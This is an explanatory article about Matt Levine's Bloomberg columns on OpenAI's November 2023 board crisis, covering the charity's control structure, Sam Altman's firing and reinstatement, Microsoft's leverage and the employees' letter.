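# Matt Levine's Money Stuff columns on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

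## OpenAI's structure and the firing of Sam Altman

Matt Levine writes Money Stuff, a daily finance newsletter that Bloomberg has published since 2015. It reaches about 500,000 readers, according to Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* (2025). Before that he was a mergers lawyer and then sold corporate derivatives at Goldman Sachs. His columns touched on AI safety because one of the safeguards against dangerous AI at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, depended on matters he knew well, namely who owns a company, who picks its directors, and whom those directors can fire.

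In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI used that safeguard and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it agreed to take him back. Levine discusses the affair in *Matt Levine*, an interview held in July 2025 (Levine and Olunkwa, 2026). He says that a nonprofit parent on top of a for-profit subsidiary "almost guarantees internal friction", and that he was more interested in how the structure generated problems than in the clash of personalities.

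### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc. Its founding documents, filed with California's attorney general alongside OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), commit it to funding the research, development and distribution of AI for the public benefit. The charity has no stock, so nobody can own a share of it. Its income and assets may not be used to enrich any private person, and if it closes, any assets left after paying its debts must go to another charity or to government. OpenAI later described its mission more ambitiously, as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

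By 2019, OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. A charity can accept donations but has no shares to sell, so that March OpenAI (2019) announced a new business under the charity, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold something like start-up equity in the new company, with a limit on their returns.

That limit, the profit cap, set the total an investor could ever receive as a multiple of the amount invested. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and any return above that belonged to the charity. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected lower multiples in later rounds. A hundredfold return is exceptional even in venture capital, so the cap would have made no difference to investors if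 OpenAI had been merely successful. It was meant for the extreme case in which AGI arrived and produced, as OpenAI expected, "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe its backers.

The cap determined who got the money, but the charity's board kept control of the company. Every investor and employee signed papers, with a large purple box at the top, accepting that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter (its published statement of principles) came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the business, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

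By 2023 the chain of control had another link. The charity wholly owned a manager company, OpenAI GP LLC, and that manager had the power to govern the for-profit business. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee against the company's later restructuring plans, quotes OpenAI's own website of June 2023 to this effect, along with an operating agreement that put the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". (OpenAI replaced this whole arrangement in October 2025, so what follows describes the structure of 2023 only.)

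Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's outside money. The UK's competition authority, which examined the partnership, lists investments of $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Newspapers in November 2023 put the total at about $13 billion, though Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, noted reports that Microsoft had so far delivered only a fraction of the promised cash. Microsoft got the usual protections of a financial investor but no right to appoint a director. It did, however, own the data centres where OpenAI trained and ran its models.

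Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, used a corporate chart and investor documents to show that the charity held full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and outside investors. These rights are the legal powers to appoint and remove the people in charge and to decide what the company does. Venture firms such as Sequoia and Tiger Global had bought in through tender offers, which are organised purchases of existing shares, and had no board seats. Mathews also found no sign of a "key man" clause, a common term that protects investors when a named executive leaves.

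Employees were in a similar position, except that far more of their personal wealth was at stake. They held shares in the business but had no vote on who ran it. Another tender offer, at a valuation of $86 billion, was about to let them sell some of those shares.

### Who could fire whom

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors and can replace them if they dislike a decision. A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe a duty to its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general, in this case those of Delaware and California, can enforce that duty. OpenAI's charter, which Fortune (2023) quoted that week, described the duty as a fiduciary one, meaning a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

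Two months after the firing, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) considered what loyalty requires of a director in that position. Directors must usually be free of conflicts of interest, and the firm saw no apparent conflict here, unless the directors had acted mainly to entrench themselves. But being free of conflicts only makes a director fit to decide. The requirement gives little guidance on whether firing a popular chief executive serves humanity, so it left the board with very wide discretion.

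The directors also chose each other. The charity's bylaws of January 2016 made the serving directors its only "members", and only members could elect or remove a director. The certificate of incorporation, from a month earlier, provided for no members. The two documents are hard to reconcile, but neither gave anyone outside the board a vote.

The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* names the six directors on OpenAI's board in early November 2023. Three had co-founded OpenAI and worked there: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the outsiders held equity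 in OpenAI.

The bylaws let the members remove a director at any time, with or without cause. They could do it without a meeting or prior notice if a majority signed a written consent. With six directors, a majority meant four signatures. Earlier in 2023 the board had also included Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, and four votes out of nine would not have been a majority.

Written consent of the members mattered because the board's ordinary procedures would have revealed the plan. A special board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and a board decision without a meeting required every director to agree. The bylaws as written, however, allowed four members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board by signing a written consent, without telling either. The four, as the whole remaining board, could then dismiss Altman as chief executive, since the board could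 remove any officer with or without cause. Whether they took exactly these steps is less certain. The public copy of the bylaws dates from 2016 and limits the board to seven, but OpenAI listed eight directors in 2019, so the members had presumably amended at least that clause by then.

Altman had publicly endorsed this arrangement. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* reports that, at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he said the world should not trust him because nobody should trust any one person with such a technology. He pointed out that he had no super-voting shares, the stock with extra votes that some technology founders use to keep control of their companies. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important."

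### 17 to 19 November 2023

Five months later, four directors did so. At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with the whole board except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was being fired. Brockman learned of his own removal from the board in a separate call shortly afterwards. Brockman posted this account that night, and *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reported it.

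According to the announcement from OpenAI (2023), the board fired Altman because it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to give up the chair but stay at the company and report to her. He resigned within hours ("based on today's news, i quit"), and several senior researchers left the same day.

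Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. The venture investors had not known beforehand. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% after the announcement, a loss that Robison put at nearly $47 billion of market value.

By Saturday, efforts to reverse Altman's firing were under way. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) gathered the reports as they came in, many of them from anonymous sources. Forbes reported that investors wanted to work with Microsoft to threaten lawsuits and the withdrawal of computing resources. The New York Times reported that Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new AI company. The Verge reported that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and bring Altman back, then wavered and missed a five o'clock deadline meant to prevent mass resignations.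 That night Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company was optimistic about Altman's return.

On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge. Murati, whom the board had appointed to replace him two days earlier, was among the executives pressing the directors to reinstate him and resign. Candidates for a new board included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and someone from Microsoft. According to Semafor's *Former Twitch Chief Executive Emmett Shear to become interim CEO at OpenAI* (2023), people close to the talks still thought a deal was possible at 5 p.m., but the talks failed that evening over who would sit on the new board.

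According to these reports, the sticking point had moved from Altman's job to control of the charity. No one else in the talks could outvote the directors, so the only option was to persuade them to leave, and on Sunday they declined. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*, citing The Information, quotes an internal memo to employees that described removing Altman as the "only path" to fulfilling the mission.

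Late that night Sutskever told staff that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would be interim chief executive. Shear was the third person to lead OpenAI in three days. In his first public message, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reprints in full, he conceded that the board had handled the removal "very badly". He promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days and to push for changes in governance if the findings justified them. Microsoft had offered Altman a job before most of OpenAI's staff had read the message.

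### What the public knew of the board's reasons

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example, and OpenAI declined to say what he had been less than candid about. According to Fortune (2023), a leading theory at the time was that the board feared Altman was turning the technology into products faster than anyone could make it safe.

Some evidence suggested that concerns about AI safety contributed to Altman's firing. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that Sutskever suggested at a staff meeting that the board had to act if OpenAI's AGI was to benefit everyone, and that some employees took him to mean the company was moving too fast. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that Altman and the board had disagreed about safety, the speed of development and commercialisation. The choice of Shear was consistent with this explanation, since he had publicly favoured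 slowing down work on advanced AI.

Two people who had spoken to the board denied it. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication, according to the full text in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Shear wrote that he had checked before taking the job and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety".

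These denials deserve some weight, but they rule out less than they seem to. Both men were repeating what directors had told them, and Lightcap admitted in the same memo that the announcement had surprised management. Neither statement rules out a dispute about oversight. Sutskever reportedly told employees that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise the development of AI, which is close to what the official announcement said. A board can stop trusting a chief executive's word without disagreeing with him about any particular product or danger, and for a board whose job was to watch over AGI, that would still be a safety matter in the broad sense. This reading seems to fit all the statements of that weekend best, but it was still a guess, because nobody outside had seen an example of what Altman was supposed to have concealed or misstated.

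When Levine wrote his first column on the firing, on Monday 20 November, he could look up the board's powers but not its reasons for firing Altman. Fuller accounts came out over the following weeks and years.

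## Levine on 20 November: legal control against money

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on Sunday 19 November, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Altman later wrote that when he decided to join Microsoft that evening, it was clear that this was "the best path for me and the team". Nadella also said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft was thus offering to hire people whose work it already financed at OpenAI, while intending to keep financing OpenAI.

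Microsoft had prepared the offer within about a day of the firing. According to court filings that GeekWire examined in early 2026, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, on Saturday evening. Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Courthouse News reported that Nadella later testified, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing". He feared that they would otherwise go to Google, Musk's company xAI or a new company of their own.

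Levine's column of Monday 20 November opened with a section called "Who Controls OpenAI?". This account is based on passages that other writers quoted. The Tynan Files' *The future of AI is the revenge of Clippy* quotes his summary of the firing: "Apparently the board felt" that Altman was commercialising OpenAI's products too aggressively, and that this raised the risk of a rogue AI. Levine was wise to write "apparently", since Lightcap and Shear had both denied that the dispute was about safety. But his argument about control applies whatever the board's motive was.

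### "But they have the money"

*The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) quotes the core of Levine's argument. "The board has all the governance rights, and the investors have none", he wrote, and then added, "But they have the money." He said the board could keep running OpenAI forever "as a technical matter of controlling the relevant legal entities", but asked "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?" if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft.

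A board that controls a company can give orders to its employees but cannot make them stay. If the staff had left, the directors would still have controlled the ChatGPT business, the existing models and a contract with Microsoft. But they would have had almost nobody to build the next model or make it safe, and building safe AGI was the charity's whole purpose. The departures would not have slowed AI development either, because the same researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

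Levine also made the point with a picture. A reader commenting on the blog Kottke described an ordinary organisation chart followed by a second one, annotated "to make the actual relationship clear". The technology blogger Gruber (2023) called this "slightly annotated" version of OpenAI's own diagram "funniest-because-it's-true" and declined to spoil the joke. Gruber thought the board was wrong to believe it controlled OpenAI.

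Investors did have some governance rights. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, also among the filings that GeekWire examined, gave them approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payouts to investors, mergers and dissolution. Approval required a majority weighted by money contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had an effective veto. But the reported list does not include hiring or firing the chief executive, which was the question that mattered that weekend, so Levine was right on that point.

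His "they" is more of a simplification. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that most of the venture firms had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April, at a $29 billion valuation. That money went to the people who sold the shares, so these firms had little to withhold from OpenAI itself. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that only Microsoft had put significant cash and resources directly into the company. The investors' interests also diverged once Microsoft made its offer. If the staff moved, Microsoft would have the team, while the venture firms would own stakes in a company that might be worthless. Mathews reported on Monday that some of these firms were still exploring a lawsuit against the board.

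### A hypothetical in which the board wins

Levine also imagined OpenAI's structure working as its designers had hoped. In the passage that the programmer Willison (2023) quotes, the investors wail and gnash their teeth, but "that is what they agreed to, and they had no legal recourse". The board and a new chief executive pay the investors their capped return, say "bye" and go back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. A well-governed superintelligence then solves all of humanity's problems, nobody needs Microsoft products, and capitalism ends.

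The payment in this story is the most that the 100-fold profit cap allowed. An investor who had put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, an example that Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025) also uses. If the investor's share of OpenAI's profits would eventually have come to $3 billion without a cap, the investor would get $1 billion and the charity would get the other $2 billion. If the share came to only $400 million, the investor would keep all of it and the charity would get none of it. The board really can say goodbye once the investor has received the full $1 billion, because OpenAI then owes nothing more.

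Under its 2023 agreement, OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay off all its investors, according to expert testimony reported by Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Microsoft's share was $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested, and from 2025 that amount was to grow by 20% a year until OpenAI paid it. Levine later estimated the total for all investors at about $272 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Kahn reported that OpenAI might be on track for $1 billion of revenue in 2023, so $275 billion was 275 years of revenue at that rate, before any costs.

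The hypothetical starts after OpenAI has succeeded. By then somebody has financed the work to the end, the researchers have stayed to finish it, and OpenAI needs nothing more from its investors. The real OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million, and Kahn doubted whether it could keep operating without more cash from Microsoft. It also depended on Microsoft's data centres, so the line about nobody needing any Microsoft products did not fit its actual situation.

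In *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, Levine (2025) described his "dumb simple model" of OpenAI, in which a charity controls a company that does the work, and investors are entitled to cash from future profits, until recently up to a cap. On that model, the board's legal rights are worth most once the profits have arrived, because it can then pay the investors off and ignore them. In November 2023, the board used those rights while OpenAI still needed the investors and the staff.

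### Funding, computing power and staff

"They have the money" could describe several kinds of pressure. Microsoft could stop paying OpenAI, cut off its computing power or hire its staff. These options differ a good deal in how much they would have cost Microsoft and whether OpenAI could have resisted them.

Microsoft had some leverage because it still owed OpenAI money. Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* that Microsoft had split the investment into instalments and had paid only a fraction in cash. A significant portion was to come as cloud computing. Suspending the next instalment would have hurt OpenAI, which was losing money, but Microsoft had promised the funds and OpenAI might have sued.

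Cutting off computing power would have done damage much faster. Specialised AI chips were scarce, so OpenAI could not easily have moved its business to another provider, and Kahn thought Microsoft could do serious harm before OpenAI's lawyers got to court. But Microsoft had contractual obligations here too. It had agreed to deliver supercomputers of particular sizes, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, though it was unclear how much computing OpenAI was guaranteed. Microsoft would also have been harming a supplier whose technology it used in Windows, Office and GitHub. Its right to run OpenAI's existing models itself would have limited the disruption, but would not have given it new models. Forbes had reported on Saturday that investors hoped to enlist Microsoft in a threat of this kind, but Nadella promised, at least in public, to keep supplying OpenAI with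 computing power.

Microsoft's offer relied on OpenAI employees' willingness to leave. The board had no vote on it, and Microsoft could make it without stopping payments or switching off servers. The staff were already discontented. On the weekend of the firing, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

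Microsoft made it less expensive for OpenAI's employees to resign. They had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, which gave them a strong reason to stay. By Monday, however, the sale was likely to collapse unless Altman came back, so staying under the existing board no longer protected that money. Microsoft, meanwhile, had budgeted to replace the equity of those who left. By Monday evening, nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave.

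Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She said it made the threats of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave en masse. Both witnesses had their own conduct to defend, but they were on opposite sides in November 2023 and their accounts fit together well.

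Money still mattered a great deal, because Microsoft could offer to hire OpenAI's staff only if it had the cash to match their equity and the computing power to keep them working. But cash alone would probably not have been enough. If most of the staff had backed the directors, Microsoft would have had to withhold funds or servers, risking a lawsuit and damage to its own products. Levine's second sentence, about everyone quitting, therefore explains more of the board's weakness than his better-known line about money.

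### Thompson, Aspan and Pistor

In Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0". Microsoft already had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI, including the source code and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it seemed about to hire the people who knew how to use them. Thompson acknowledged that ChatGPT and its users would have stayed behind, and the move never happened because Altman returned to OpenAI. Still, the licence makes Levine's argument considerably stronger. Researchers could have continued their work at Microsoft, whereas at an ordinary competitor they would have had to start again without OpenAI's models.

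Thompson agreed that the board was doing its job, since nobody had asked it to make money. He went further than Levine in concluding that the for-profit corporation is the only right form for a company, and he called any other view a "myth". His evidence does not support that conclusion. He says the directors had no leverage because OpenAI was not a for-profit company with enough capital to be independent, but the lack of capital is enough to explain this. A loss-making start-up with ordinary shareholders would have needed Microsoft's data centres just as badly, and its staff could have left just as easily. Aspan's article also contains counterexamples. It cites Felix Salmon of Axios on Patagonia and Novo Nordisk, where a nonprofit lives off the earnings of a business below it, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit sat above a business that consumed cash.

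Aspan used Levine's line about money to describe an era of billionaire philanthropy. Her examples include Marc Rowan and Leon Cooperman, financiers who threatened to stop giving to universities over their response to the crises in Israel and Gaza. She also read Levine as saying that Microsoft's $13 billion had "essentially" given it implicit control of OpenAI. In the sentences she quotes, Levine questions only whether the board's control would still be worth anything, and a board's control can become worthless without an investor gaining control. The comparison with donors is also only partly apt, because Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, while Rowan made no such offer to a university's faculty.

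Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia, offered the broadest reading after Altman's return. In her Jordan Times article *In AI, capital wins again*, she argued that capital usually prevails when visions for a new product or business compete, and that neither governance structures nor principled directors can be relied on to stop it. She saw the same pattern in BlackRock's retreat from its climate promises and in states' dependence on private banks. If states cannot protect their citizens from capital, she concluded, a small nonprofit "never stood a chance".

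Levine's argument, as quoted, is about one company's bargaining position and does not imply that the outcome was inevitable. Pistor's examples are also rather unlike OpenAI. BlackRock backed away from its own promise, while OpenAI's directors acted on theirs and were defeated. The parties that made up "capital" had conflicting interests that weekend, since Microsoft's plan could have wiped out the venture investors.

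Pistor is more convincing on what Microsoft wanted. She observed that it cared less about dividends than about OpenAI's products and the people who developed them. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had made a similar point in an internal email of July 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings. Hood doubted that the profit cap was "terribly constraining" and expected the real money to come from sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The cap applied only to Microsoft's return on its investment in OpenAI, not to its earnings from selling computing power and products built on OpenAI's work.

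## Levine from 21 to 27 November: the board's duty, the staff's letter and Altman's return

### The employees' letter

OpenAI's employees put their threat to leave in writing on Monday 20 November, in an open letter to the board. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints the letter in full. The employees wanted all the current directors to resign, two new lead independent directors ("such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd") to take over, and Altman and Brockman to return. Otherwise they might move to Microsoft, which they said had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Because the directors chose each other, the employees could not remove them without their cooperation.

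Nearly 500 people had signed when the letter first appeared. By the end of the day 747 of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other reports put the number at 745, which is also about 97% of the staff. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had told Altman on Friday that he was out. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," Sutskever wrote that morning, in a post that Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) quote in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. He was still a director, and the letter he signed called the directors incompetent and demanded that they resign. The other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could still outvote him.

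Most of the letter's complaints were about the directors' conduct. The employees wrote that the board had never supplied written evidence for its allegations despite many requests, had negotiated in bad faith, and had replaced Murati within two days against the company's interests. They also wrote that the board had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They did not say which director had made the remark or what the question had been, so the public could not tell whether it described a plan or answered a hypothetical.

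### Who can be trusted to destroy the work

On Tuesday 21 November, under the heading "OpenAI: Nonprofit governance", Levine treated the remark as a fair description of the directors' job, although the employees had offered it as proof that the directors were unfit.

Levine began by setting aside the $86 billion start-up and considering OpenAI, Inc. as an ordinary charity. The staff of a charity answer to its board, which answers to nobody, except perhaps its own conscience. The staff often care more about the mission than the directors do, because they work on it all day, while the directors are "fancy outsiders" who come to occasional meetings. But the staff also care more about pay and conditions, because they have rent and student loans to pay. A charity that feeds the homeless may have to choose whether to spend its next dollar on food or on salaries.

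Levine called this "a pretty standard story of agency costs", meaning the losses that arise when the people an organisation hires to pursue a goal have interests of their own. He also cited the journalist Ryan Grim's reporting on progressive advocacy groups after the killing of George Floyd. The leaders of those groups thought their staff were passing off ordinary workplace grievances as social justice. The staff thought their managers were exploiting their commitment to the cause to get away with abuses.

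The conflict at OpenAI came from its mission, which Levine paraphrased as being the first to build AGI, but only if it can be done safely. Anyone talented and driven enough to be first will probably be more enthusiastic about AI than that mission calls for. People who are very nervous about AGI would respect the safety condition, but they probably would not get there first. So the lab hires the enthusiasts and has the board watch them. The researchers are excited about their work and succeed at it, and then some outsiders tell them to slow down. Levine thought it reasonable for them to be annoyed, but also that this kind of meddling was more or less what a nonprofit board is for.

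Levine answered the letter's charge with "Yes!" He wrote that the directors might be wrong about the facts, but that destroying OpenAI's business could in principle be consistent with its mission, because OpenAI should build AGI only if it is safe. If it is unsafe, "you delete the code and burn down the building". Levine thought someone had to be willing to do that, and he gave the job to the board "because it can't be the staff's job". The staff are there to build AGI, he argued, and will be too conflicted to destroy it.

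This explains well why such a board should exist, but it does not show that the board had grounds to let OpenAI collapse in November 2023, and Levine did not say that it had them. No director had publicly claimed that OpenAI had built something unsafe. When Toner left the board on 29 November, she wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and had acted to protect their ability to supervise the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints her statement in *OpenAI: Altman Returns*.

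On Toner's account, the board needed a longer argument than Levine's. If directors cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them, they cannot know whether the AI is safe, or therefore whether the condition in the mission holds. That seems right, but it first supports replacing the chief executive, which the directors tried to do. It would support letting the company fail only if they could find no way to supervise it at all.

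### What Levine conceded to the staff

Levine added, "I don't mean to say that the board is right!" He called the directors "outside kibbitzers", people who comment on a game others are playing. He weighed employees who knew the technology but liked building it against outsiders who leaned towards scepticism about AI, and guessed he would "bet on the staff being right".

Levine could say this without giving up his argument. The staff might judge most questions about AI better than the directors and still be the wrong people to decide whether to shut the project down, because their enthusiasm and financial stake are most likely to mislead them on that question. But the point does make the board's position awkward, because a director who overrules the experts will usually look wrong, and Levine would bet that the director usually is.

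Levine then conceded a more serious problem. If the board's job was to prevent a rogue AI, he wrote, burning down OpenAI was unlikely to accomplish it, because competitors "will gleefully hire the staff". Microsoft had already offered to hire them, and its licence covered OpenAI's existing models, so the directors could not have eliminated those models by deleting OpenAI's copies. Destroying OpenAI would have served the mission only if the delay was valuable in itself or the researchers were likely to be more careful under a new employer, and Levine claimed neither.

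He also observed that a nonprofit usually needs its staff more than its board. It is in trouble if all the staff quit, but directors are "pretty replaceable". He made an exception for the many charities whose directors are also big donors and fundraisers, because losing them means losing money, but OpenAI's directors were neither. This fills a gap in his previous day's column, which contrasted the board's legal rights with the investors' money. The outside directors contributed neither money nor daily work to OpenAI, so nobody lost much if they left, as long as they signed the papers first.

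### Shares, enthusiasm and pressure to sign

The charity staff in Levine's general story worried about rent. He acknowledged that OpenAI's staff could earn millions of dollars a year and owned shares they would soon be able to sell. If the board decided that the mission required it to "zero your equity", he wrote, that might be noble, but "just economically, it is rough on the staff".

Because of the tender offer, the employees faced an immediate cost. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, and possibly others were to buy their shares in a sale that closed at the beginning of December. No money had changed hands, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its April valuation of $29 billion, so an employee whose shares had been worth $1 million in April could expect to sell them for nearly $3 million within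 weeks.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, develops a general theory from this situation. Employees on a plain salary tend to prefer a stable company, since they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Shares give them part of the gain, and AI developers are in such demand that losing a job does them little harm, so they want roughly what shareholders want. Unlike ordinary shareholders, though, they can cripple the company by walking out. The chapter calls such people "superstakeholders" and argues that OpenAI had protected its board against shareholders while giving the same incentives to people with far more leverage.

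The chapter also discusses giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not, but argues that this probably wouldn't work well. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have great influence over everyone's pay. Share awards of this kind typically run for three years, while some of the dangers may take decades to appear. Even a perfect version would deal with only part of Levine's problem, because a researcher who owned no shares could still love the work too much to stop it.

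It is hard to say how much the money mattered to the people who signed. A wish to protect their shares would explain why nearly all the staff signed, but so would admiration for Altman or dismay at the board's silence. Some signers may also have been less committed than the letter suggested. Wccftech, relaying a report by Business Insider, says that a former employee described the move to Microsoft as a bluff to get Altman back, and that others felt pressure to sign. Microsoft had said it would match their pay, but many employees did not want to work there and expected to lose out by moving.

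If so, the staff's best outcome was Altman back at OpenAI with the share sale intact, and leaving as they had threatened would have hurt them as well as the board. But the directors could not know how many would leave, and they probably could not have accepted losing even half.

### The settlement of 21 and 22 November

On Monday night Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told employees that the company was in "intense discussions" and that talks would resume in the morning, "when everyone's had a little more sleep". Thrive was leading an effort by investors to bring Altman back, and Nadella said he would not oppose it.

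OpenAI announced a deal in principle late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, reports that it took formal effect on 29 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither regained his board seat. Taylor became chairman of a board that also included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board.

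The messages that Altman and Taylor sent to the company that day, published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, contain two more terms. Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, and an independent committee of directors would oversee a review of the recent events. Taylor and Summers formed that committee, which kept D'Angelo from supervising an inquiry into his own decision. In December they chose two lawyers from WilmerHale to conduct the review.

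Casey Newton reported some of the bargaining in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*. Altman's side at first asked for his reinstatement and the resignation of every director. By holding out for a few days, the old board kept D'Angelo in place, gained some say over the new members and secured the inquiry. Newton concluded that Altman came out of the talks with "a worse deal" than he had on the day he was fired. The employees did not get everything their letter asked for either, since D'Angelo stayed and Hurd was not appointed.

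The new directors also inherited the old board's legal powers. The charity still controlled the business, and the three directors could appoint up to six more and could still fire Altman. The staff and investors had won a change in who held those powers.

### The column of 27 November

Levine returned to the subject on Monday 27 November in a column whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit*. Ten days earlier, he wrote, OpenAI had been worth $86 billion, with willing buyers and sellers at that price. Then it was apparently worth nothing, as investors talked of writing their shares down to zero and Microsoft looked likely to acquire most of the staff without paying OpenAI for them. Then there was "another boardroom coup", and Altman was back. (Levine also wrote that most of the directors who fired him "were themselves fired", though Toner announced her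 departure as a resignation.)

Levine suggested that OpenAI might now be worth less than $86 billion, because investors had discovered that its governance could wipe out their stake in a weekend. He recalled proposing on the Tuesday that the lesson was "don't invest in nonprofits at an $86 billion valuation". He also suggested that it might be worth more, because the weakness had always been there, investors had presumably allowed for it in the price, and Altman's victory would make OpenAI "less weird and nonprofit-y".

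Both answers can be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI is worth $100 billion if the board leaves the business alone and nothing if the board wrecks it. A price of $86 billion then implies a 14% chance that the board wrecks it. An investor who concluded from the crisis that the chance was really 30% would pay $70 billion. One who believed that the new directors had cut it to 5% would pay $95 billion.

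The price in the planned sale did not change. OpenAI went ahead with the tender offer and gave employees until 5 January to decide, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023). The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, one of the investors, said that OpenAI was "the same or better off" than before the crisis. The unchanged price is only weak evidence that the bad news and the good news had cancelled out. Mowshowitz, discussing Levine's column, argued that such private valuations are rather arbitrary and depend on negotiating position and on the story that everyone involved can tell.

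According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*, Levine thought nobody knew OpenAI's true value. In his view, Altman and Microsoft had beaten the board for now, but the charity's motives would keep OpenAI a risky investment. Critics of OpenAI soon quoted him in support of a less cautious reading of the settlement. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the charity had fallen under the control of its own business and, if so, to seek its dissolution. His *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* includes among its evidence Levine's remark in the same column that Microsoft "can tell OpenAI's board what to do" despite having no seat on it.

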